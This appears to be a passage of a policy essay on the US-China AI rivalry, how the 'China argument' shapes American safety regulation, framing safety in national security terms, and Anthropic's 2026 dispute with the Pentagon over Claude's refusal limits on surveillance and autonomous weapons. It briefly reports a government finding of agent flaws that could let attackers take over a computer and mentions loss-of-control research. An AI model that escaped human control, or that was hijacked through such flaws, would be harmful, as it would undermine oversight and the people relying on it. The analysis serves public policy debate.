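The third reason is that the Chinese government wants something else. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that Chinese leaders have long asked what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time, and that the AI+ Initiative fits how they imagined AI six years earlier. If he is right, restraint is a settled preference and will be harder to change. All three reasons probably contribute. Sheehan's has the advantage of explaining why the plans changed so little while Chinese models improved so much,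 but nobody has yet seen what the government would do with abundant chips.

American behaviour could change the rivalry, because talk of a race can help to produce one. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that Chinese officials would have two logical responses if they came to believe American companies' claim that the leader in AI will dominate the world permanently. They could race to catch up, or they could try to stop American progress, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Americans would see either response as proof that they had been right, which fits Wendt's sequence of gesture and response.

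There is a little evidence of the effect. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people arguing for safety measures in China. One remark at a conference shows that people noticed the talk of a race, but it is far from enough to show that the talk changed policy.

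### The American position

In October 2022, Joe Biden's administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips in order to stay ahead. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump's administration rejected much of the Biden administration's reasoning about AGI but kept the aim of beating China.

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The AI Action Plan, released that July, called on the government to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and discourage states from regulating AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it also described winning the race as "imperative" for the United States and its allies.

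Trump's own statements in the autumn of 2026 were less consistent. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump replied the next day, "We can put guardrails". But he gave no details, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also ruled out working with China on AI, saying that a country in the lead does not open the technology up to others.

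On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI in general. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump had not softened on China. The Russian newspaper site MK.ru reported him saying at a White House event that the race would have only a winner and a loser, and that he doubted there was such a thing as second place (*Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, 2026).

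At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that might control or stifle AI. If Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) is accurate, he said in early December that the microchip was the most powerful weapon in the world and that victory would go to whoever first achieved superiority in AI.

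These statements acknowledge more of the risks than Vance's speech in Paris did, and they allow for controls that American companies impose on themselves. The accord gives China no say over American AI and does not bind the government, so Trump could accept it without compromising the aim of staying ahead. He refused slowdowns, shared development and international rules, which would have reduced America's relative power.

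### The Chinese position

China regulates AI more heavily at home. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. The rules show that the government is willing to burden its own companies, which weakens the claim that regulation would give China the lead. But because they mainly concern what people read and say, they are little evidence of how seriously the government takes the risk of losing control of AI.

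Abroad, Beijing presents itself as the champion of cooperation on AI. Three days after the American Action Plan appeared in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at an annual conference in Shanghai. At the July 2026 conference, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards and said, according to The Daily Jagran, that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". When the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents that September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing was ready for dialogue. In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but the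 article describes no specific safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed on.

A realist would not be persuaded, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from rules that restrain the leader and from technology that everyone shares. Even if Xi is sincere about human control, his argument also suits a country that is behind. A better test would be whether China accepts a limit that requires it to give something up, such as a restriction on its own most capable models or foreign inspection of its data centres. General calls for coordination and agreements to talk do not meet that test.

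Xi's offers also compete directly with American aims. He has promised to help developing countries build up their AI, and has proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Trump administration wants these countries to use American chips and models, so both governments are competing to supply the rest of the world. Cheap, useful products released early are an advantage in this contest, and neither side needs superintelligence to win it.

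### How far the forecast holds

The rivalry is a safe assumption for planning over the next three to five years, but a weaker one over ten. It survived a change of president in 2025 that reversed much else in American AI policy. In 2026 it survived the two leaders' summit in Washington, an agreement to talk about AI incidents, and public warnings from the heads of the leading American companies. China's wish to catch up and America's wish to stay ahead also have causes outside AI, including China's economic growth and the dispute over Taiwan.

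The race for superintelligence is much less fixed. China's government has not clearly entered it, and the American government's idea of victory changed from one administration to the next. Even the people closest to the race can change their minds about it within a few years. In 2017, as Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he firmly advocated winning it, and in September 2026 he asked the industry to slow down. But Chinese leaders could also come to believe that superintelligence is worth racing for, and the rivalry would give them a strong reason to race.

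## What happens to safety proposals when opponents invoke China

The case for taking rivalry as given also assumes that governments reject or reverse proposals that seem to reduce their relative power. American politics offers a test, because opponents of AI regulation regularly argue that it would let China win the AI race. If the assumption is right, that argument should usually defeat a proposed regulation or lead to its repeal after it passes.

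### Federal testing of new models

Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of potentially dangerous AI systems to give the government their safety test results before release. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump supporters who feared Chinese dominance welcomed the repeal.

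DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the repeal. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said R1 showed that Trump was right to repeal Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But the Republicans had promised the repeal about six months before R1 came out, so Sacks was defending a decision his party had already made. The repeal also removed less than it seemed to. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules under Biden's order but had not finalized them, according to *United States*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

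In June 2026 Trump signed his own testing order, which asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Two months earlier, Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability that alarmed officials.

In this case, the China argument did change a measure. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he did not want to undermine America's position against China (Reuters, *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, 2026). That version gave the government up to 90 days' access to new models (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The signed order seeks 30 days and rules out any licensing requirement, whereas one early draft would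 have made testing mandatory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A legal commentary describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*).

So the argument delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped weaken it, but did not stop it. The president had scrapped one testing scheme, but he adopted another once he saw a specific danger. Both this order and the White House accord that he and six companies signed in September rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

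### The attempt to ban state laws

Because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, the states have done much of the regulating. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Republicans later tied to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Supporters relied heavily on arguments about China. Adverts for the ban warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to the legal site Lawfare, and a technology lobbyist said that state-by-state rules would slow America down in the race. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that Trump's technology advisers supported it.

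On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. The law blog Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the ban's opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued the AI laws their states already had, and some disliked putting broadband grants at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. Parents whose children had died after online harm wrote to Congress against the ban. Safety advocates also opposed it, but most of the other opponents were not thinking about loss of control.

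Opposition to the ban was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how Cruz and Blackburn tried to agree on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and performers' rights. Cruz said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. When the deal collapsed, he too voted to remove the ban, and he blamed its defeat on a list of enemies that included China.

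Republicans tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a milder attempt in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

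None of these attempts had produced a statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the change. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), neither a Republican state legislator nor a privacy campaigner expected a comprehensive new law within a year.

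Pressure from Washington has worked better against individual states. That Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia of Utah, had proposed a bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would let mistreated whistleblowers sue them. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill. The bill required little more than California already did, so the cost of complying can hardly explain why it failed. Utah's Republican legislature had more reason than California's Democratic one to listen to Trump.

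### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release and to be able to shut them down. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

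Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Smaller models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also worried about holding back innovation. That worry overlaps with the China argument, but Newsom was defending an industry based largely in his own state.

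A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and has been in force since January 2026. Opponents of state laws were widely using the China argument by then. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said that a patchwork of such laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

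Another California bill, SB 813, would have let state-licensed private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. It did not become law in 2025, and critics objected mainly to this protection.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched the political fund Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund chose the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the act in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

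Other states have also taken up AI regulation, including Illinois with SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a technology trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it.

California, New York and the federal government all considered a stricter measure before they settled on a weaker one.

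| | Stricter version | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Safety tests before release, a means of shutting models down, lawsuits over serious harm | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| **New York** | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million | Published safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $3 million |
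| **Federal government** | Mandatory testing in one draft, up to 90 days of government access in another | Voluntary testing for up to 30 days |

Measures that demand little of AI companies have usually passed despite the China argument. There is much less evidence about demanding ones, since none of these proposals would have made a company stop developing more capable models for a long time. SB 1047 was probably the most demanding, and California's legislature passed it before the governor vetoed it for other reasons. Advocates may also have dropped more demanding ideas before a vote because they expected the China argument to succeed.

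The state laws are also a weak test of the assumption, which concerns governments that compete for power with other countries. The balance of power with China is the president's responsibility, not the California legislature's. Trump's decision to delay and weaken his own testing order fits the assumption better than anything that happened in California or New York.

### What safety rules would cost

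In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten around the beginning of December 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how much various safety demands would add to the cost of training a model. He assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years.

| Demand | Added cost |
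|---|---|
| Publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers, testing for catastrophic abilities and reporting the results | About 1% |
| Outside safety audits and checks on where chips are | Perhaps another 1% |
| A mutual pause | No estimate |

Alexander based the first figure on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models. He put these at about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself. He guessed that training OpenAI's next big model would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add a tenth of a percent. People at AI companies told him that the main burdens were staff, complexity and delay, and suggested 1 percent instead.

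If all the demands with cost estimates together add 2 percent to training costs, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander does not convert this into time, but if a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and smaller advantages are worth proportionately less on a logarithmic scale, the company loses between three and six days of its lead.

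Wilson (2024) had already argued, in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, that safety testing costs too little, relative to training, to slow innovation. The main published objection to Alexander, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, is that such estimates miss how rules slow a whole organisation. Facebook's legal department, for example, makes up about 2.5 percent of its staff but slows the company by much more than that. Rules also tend to grow once they exist. Alexander's increase from a tenth of a percent to 1 percent was meant to cover such hidden costs, but it rests on informal conversations. Even if the true total were 20 percent, the same calculation would give a loss of only one or two months.

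Some of Alexander's readers objected to the second figure. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that checking where chips are would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres, which would cost far more than 1 percent. Another pointed out that advocates often ask for a cap on the computing power used to train a model, a demand whose cost Alexander did not estimate. A cap fixed at today's level would cost companies more every year as their computing power grew.

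The American lead may also be shorter than Alexander assumed. An article in Lawfare argues that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed despite three years of tightening chip controls. According to the article, Chinese models with freely available weights account for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Low prices explain some of that popularity, so it does not prove that the models are equally capable. But China sometimes catches up within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1. If the lead is four months, holding back a model for 30 days would use up a quarter of it, and 90 days would use up three quarters. The loss would be smaller if the company kept developing its next model in the meantime, as Trump's order allows.

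Alexander's 1 to 2 percent is a good answer to people who say that SB 53 will lose the race, but it doesn't cover a long pause, which he leaves out because most people who want one want it to be mutual. If the United States stopped alone for a year, it would give up between half and all of the lead he assumes. Even a mutual pause could put the United States at a disadvantage, because China could keep improving its chips while neither side trained new models. Alexander concedes this in a footnote, and says that a fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chip development, wait until it had caught up, or compensate the Americans in some other way. He also expects that fear of China could become a relevant objection to safety rules in the 2030s, if the rules are much stricter by then and China has enough chips of its own.

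### Whether the people who invoke China mean it

If the rules cost so little, companies may be invoking China simply because they do not want to be regulated. They have used the same argument against other kinds of regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has described similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules.

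Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

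Alexander thinks some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, contradict themselves by invoking competition with China while supporting the sale of advanced chips to it. By the estimates he cites, those sales could cut America's advantage in new computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times, a far larger loss than any safety law would cause. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by the following May, although none had shipped by then.

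To Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology, and selling chips to China serves that aim, so his position may be sincere. But if sales matter more than having the most capable model, adding 1 percent to the cost of training such a model does little harm.

There is better evidence that many officials are sincere. Shepardson notes that a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports despite criticism from companies including Nvidia. An administration that invoked China only to please technology companies would probably not have done that. Senator Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI it will "fall behind everywhere", yet he voted with 98 other senators to let states keep regulating it. People can fear China and still accept safety rules that they think are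 worth the drawbacks.

This difference in motives affects what advocates can achieve by answering the argument. An official who sincerely fears losing to China may change his mind if he learns that a rule would shorten the American lead by only a few days, or if he sees the danger in a model like Mythos. A company that objects to the rule for other reasons can accept that estimate and still oppose the rule.

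## Making the case for safety in national security terms

Officials who sincerely fear losing to China may listen to a safety argument that starts from that fear. To engage a government on its own terms, an advocate picks something the state already wants, such as keeping biological weapons away from terrorists, and shows how a safety measure would help. She describes the measure in the words officials use for other threats and takes it to the agencies that handle those threats.

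Some safety advocates recommended this approach after Trump won the 2024 election. They expected his administration to oppose restrictions on American companies and to ignore treaties that brought the United States no immediate benefit. They therefore suggested working where safety and American interests overlap, for instance by protecting AI companies from foreign spies or controlling AI that could help people make weapons. They thought new projects should at least avoid openly opposing the administration's interests.

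One difficulty is that a government's view of its interests can change. The same advocates expected Trump to tighten controls on chip sales to China, but by the end of 2025 he was loosening them.

### Translation and pretence

An advocate can honestly use national security terms to express a reason she already holds. If she fears losing control of AI, she can truthfully tell a general that a weapon is no use if it might ignore orders. But she is being dishonest if she argues from a premise she thinks is false, for example by telling the general that America must reach superintelligence first when she thinks nobody should build it.

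Chip rules are a harder case. Suppose an advocate wants to keep advanced chips out of China because she thinks this would slow the arrival of superintelligence. She meets an official who wants America to win the race but opposes the rules. She can sincerely tell him, "If you want to win, you should support these rules," even though she rejects the goal of winning.

Safety advocates have disagreed about whether to argue in national security terms. A blogger who opposed building superintelligence any time soon complained that what the American government was doing in the name of winning the AI race was making it lose, and that it should at least try to win. A critic found it strange for the blogger to correct the mistakes of people pursuing a goal the blogger thought disastrous. A defender replied that the rules at issue were a good idea on both the blogger's view and the government's, so it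 was useful to show officials that their own view supported the rules.

The defender is right about the logic, but an official who accepts the argument may come to believe more firmly in the race. He can then apply that belief to data centres, testing and treaties, where it leads him away from what the advocate wants. In the race model's terms, she may have lengthened the lead but also increased enmity. People also tend to drop the word "if" when they repeat the argument, and "this helps us beat China" never included it. An advocate who wants the United States to stay ahead can say that honestly, but one who hopes for a joint pause would do better to give a security reason she shares, such as the danger of more groups being able to train a model that helps with cyberattacks.

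Pretence is also risky because safety advocates publish so much of their reasoning. Officials who discover that an advocate's stated reason was false will probably discount her next argument, and she may need their support most when she asks the government to slow down.

### What security agencies can offer

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to test its models and develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. A university or charity could not have done the same work. Security agencies can also keep the results secret, which matters when a full account of a model's abilities would help an attacker.

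Advocates also hope that security work will survive a change of government. Both American parties want to keep dangerous weapons from terrorists, whereas "AI safety" can sound like one party's project. The history of two government institutes gives some evidence on whether this hope is justified.

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. In 2025, each government changed its institute's name and mission.

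| | Mandate before | Mandate after |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain**: AI Safety Institute, renamed AI Security Institute in February 2025 | Misuse, harm to society, unsafe systems and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with bias and free speech ruled out |
| **United States**: AI Safety Institute, renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 | The science of AI safety, guidance for developers, tests before release | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, voluntary standards, risks from foreign models, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation |

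Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change three days after Vance's speech in Paris. He said the institute's work would not change, and its work on loss of control largely didn't. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It also kept studying how AI can persuade people. People who cared about bias lost the most, which is one reason AI ethics researchers distrust this strategy.

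The American institute lost more. Its new mandate did not mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" is awkward for a danger that people may be able to demonstrate only when it is too late. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", so presenting regulation as a security measure did not protect it from his suspicion. But the centre's technical work continued. Later in 2025 its staff found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them. Trump's AI Action Plan also gave the centre a part in research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

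The American institute outlived Biden's executive order, although many people had expected it to disappear too. Its usefulness to security officials probably helped, but AI companies also wanted to keep it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had joined a 2024 appeal to Congress to make it permanent. The British institute's survival is weaker evidence, since the same government was in office before and after the change. Britain kept a large programme on loss of control under the new name and the United States did not, so much still depended on what each government wanted.

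### How an issue becomes a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how governments come to treat something as a security matter, a process they called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Somebody with standing, such as a president or a general, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, and that only exceptional measures can save it. If the audience accepts this, the issue is securitised, and the government can do things that people would normally resist, such as imposing secrecy or overriding ordinary rules. The theory is about how people come to agree that something is a threat, so it applies whether the threat is real or imaginary. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde usually preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

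In this theory, the exceptional measure depends heavily on what the threat endangers. If AI endangers humanity, the measure might be a joint halt, but if Chinese AI endangers the United States, it is likely to be faster AI development. An advocate may warn of the danger to humanity and find that officials act on the danger from China instead.

Critics of "AGI realism" think this has already happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used that name in 2024 for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and America must lead in building it. The critics reply that technological superiority often fails to win wars, as the United States found in Afghanistan, because most wars are limited and a government will commit only so much to winning them. They also expect other states, possibly including some current friends, to band together against a country that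 seeks to dominate. They think treating every advance in AI as a security matter makes the race worse. After DeepSeek released R1, for instance, Americans worried mostly that the company was Chinese. The critics thought it would have been more useful to worry that anyone could download a powerful model and use it without restrictions.

These are good objections to seeking American dominance, but they leave room for a narrower use of security arguments. One of the critics concedes that it is probably too late for governments to stop treating AI as a security issue, and suggests that advocates try to influence which parts of AI governments treat as one. These could include the open release of dangerous models, the use of AI in weapons and very rapid increases in capability. Advocates who stay out of the discussion leave that choice to people who want to treat all of AI as a contest.

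The safety researcher who criticised the Center for AI Safety's 2023 newsletter had a more specific complaint about its language. The newsletter described smuggling, purchases of weaker chips that were still legal, and investment in Chinese factories as efforts by "China" to keep its access to chips. The researcher objected that this turned the actions of many companies and people into a single national plan. He added that Google and Microsoft care much more about each other's supply of chips than about Alibaba's. Advocates can easily avoid this problem and still make a security argument. They can say that smugglers sold chips to Chinese companies, which is specific enough for customs officers to act on. The researcher later joined the British institute as a civil servant, so he evidently did not think that careful language ruled out working for a government.

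### How safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a more damaging objection. They argue that the security argument has lowered the standard of safety. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, and that in a democracy society should decide how much danger to accept. He gave nuclear engineers a threshold to design for by proposing an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

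No government or international body has agreed on such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have used their own judgement instead, and have used the supposed race with China to justify putting AI into military systems quickly. They think terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have lost the strict meanings they had in engineering, so a system can appear to meet a military standard without meeting it. Soldiers and civilians might die as a result, and adversaries could exploit the system's weaknesses.

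But they also argue partly from national security, warning that unreliable AI would weaken American forces against China. Starr also did his work during the nuclear arms race, which suggests that rivalry alone does not force a country to give up strict thresholds. Advocates could therefore cite national security when demanding that AI meet the standards the Pentagon already applies to other systems. The objection still counts heavily against anyone who promotes military AI as a way to stay ahead and lets its developers decide whether it is safe.

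### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the American military to such a limit. The company had long presented itself as both concerned about safety and committed to American security, so its dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a good test of what that position can achieve.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance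 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

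Anthropic's chief executive refused, largely in national security terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said today's AI was too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. He appealed to democratic values in his argument against surveillance. He had made similar arguments in an essay the month before, so he seems to have sincerely held the national security views he used to express his safety concerns.

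It did not work. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The designation eventually rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that the Pentagon kept seeking a contract with it afterwards. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case also required sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

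A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority worried that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to engage when the military expected it to. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

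The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which matters to anyone considering a similar partnership. If Lin is right, a company that works with the military risks punishment for criticising it in public. If the appeals court is right, the company may say what it likes about AI policy but can lose its military work if it insists on limits. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

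Anthropic's opponents used arguments about AI risk against it. At the hearing in May, one of the judges who later ruled for the Pentagon called the model "a fundamental black box" and another stressed that it was unpredictable (both are quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In November, a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's own statements about the threats from frontier AI in support of the Pentagon (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Safety advocates cannot assume that a government persuaded of the danger will trust the people who warned about it.

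Anthropic still benefited from its standing in national security. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes briefs supporting the company from retired senior military officers and former national security officials. Civilian agencies have also kept buying. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes a 27 October agreement that offers Claude at a 40 percent discount to all three branches of the federal government and to state and local governments. By Anthropic's count, which nobody has independently verified, weekly users of its government product had grown about eightfold since February.

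So years of cooperation gave Anthropic access, money and allies, but no power to stop the military from using AI as it wished. The dispute is only an indirect test of safety policy, because it was about surveillance and weapons rather than who can shut down a superintelligent system. But it fits the administration's other decisions. Trump has accepted voluntary testing and internal controls, which apply to companies, while his administration punished a company that tried to limit the state. Security arguments are likely to work better for measures that apply to companies than for those that limit the state.

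### When influence looks like a bid for power

Hegseth's talk of a veto points to another difficulty. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argues that AI safety advocates tend to do things that increase their own power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their concerns, and try to keep research and models from being released. Outsiders cannot easily tell sincere motives from selfish ones, so they judge these actions by their effect on the balance of power and resist them. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, cites as examples public criticism of billionaire funding and the rise of a movement for open-source AI.

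The Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic resembles what Ngo describes. Trump accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military, and after the September ruling a senior Pentagon official celebrated that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which a company trying to seize control would be unlikely to do, but the offer did not remove the suspicion.

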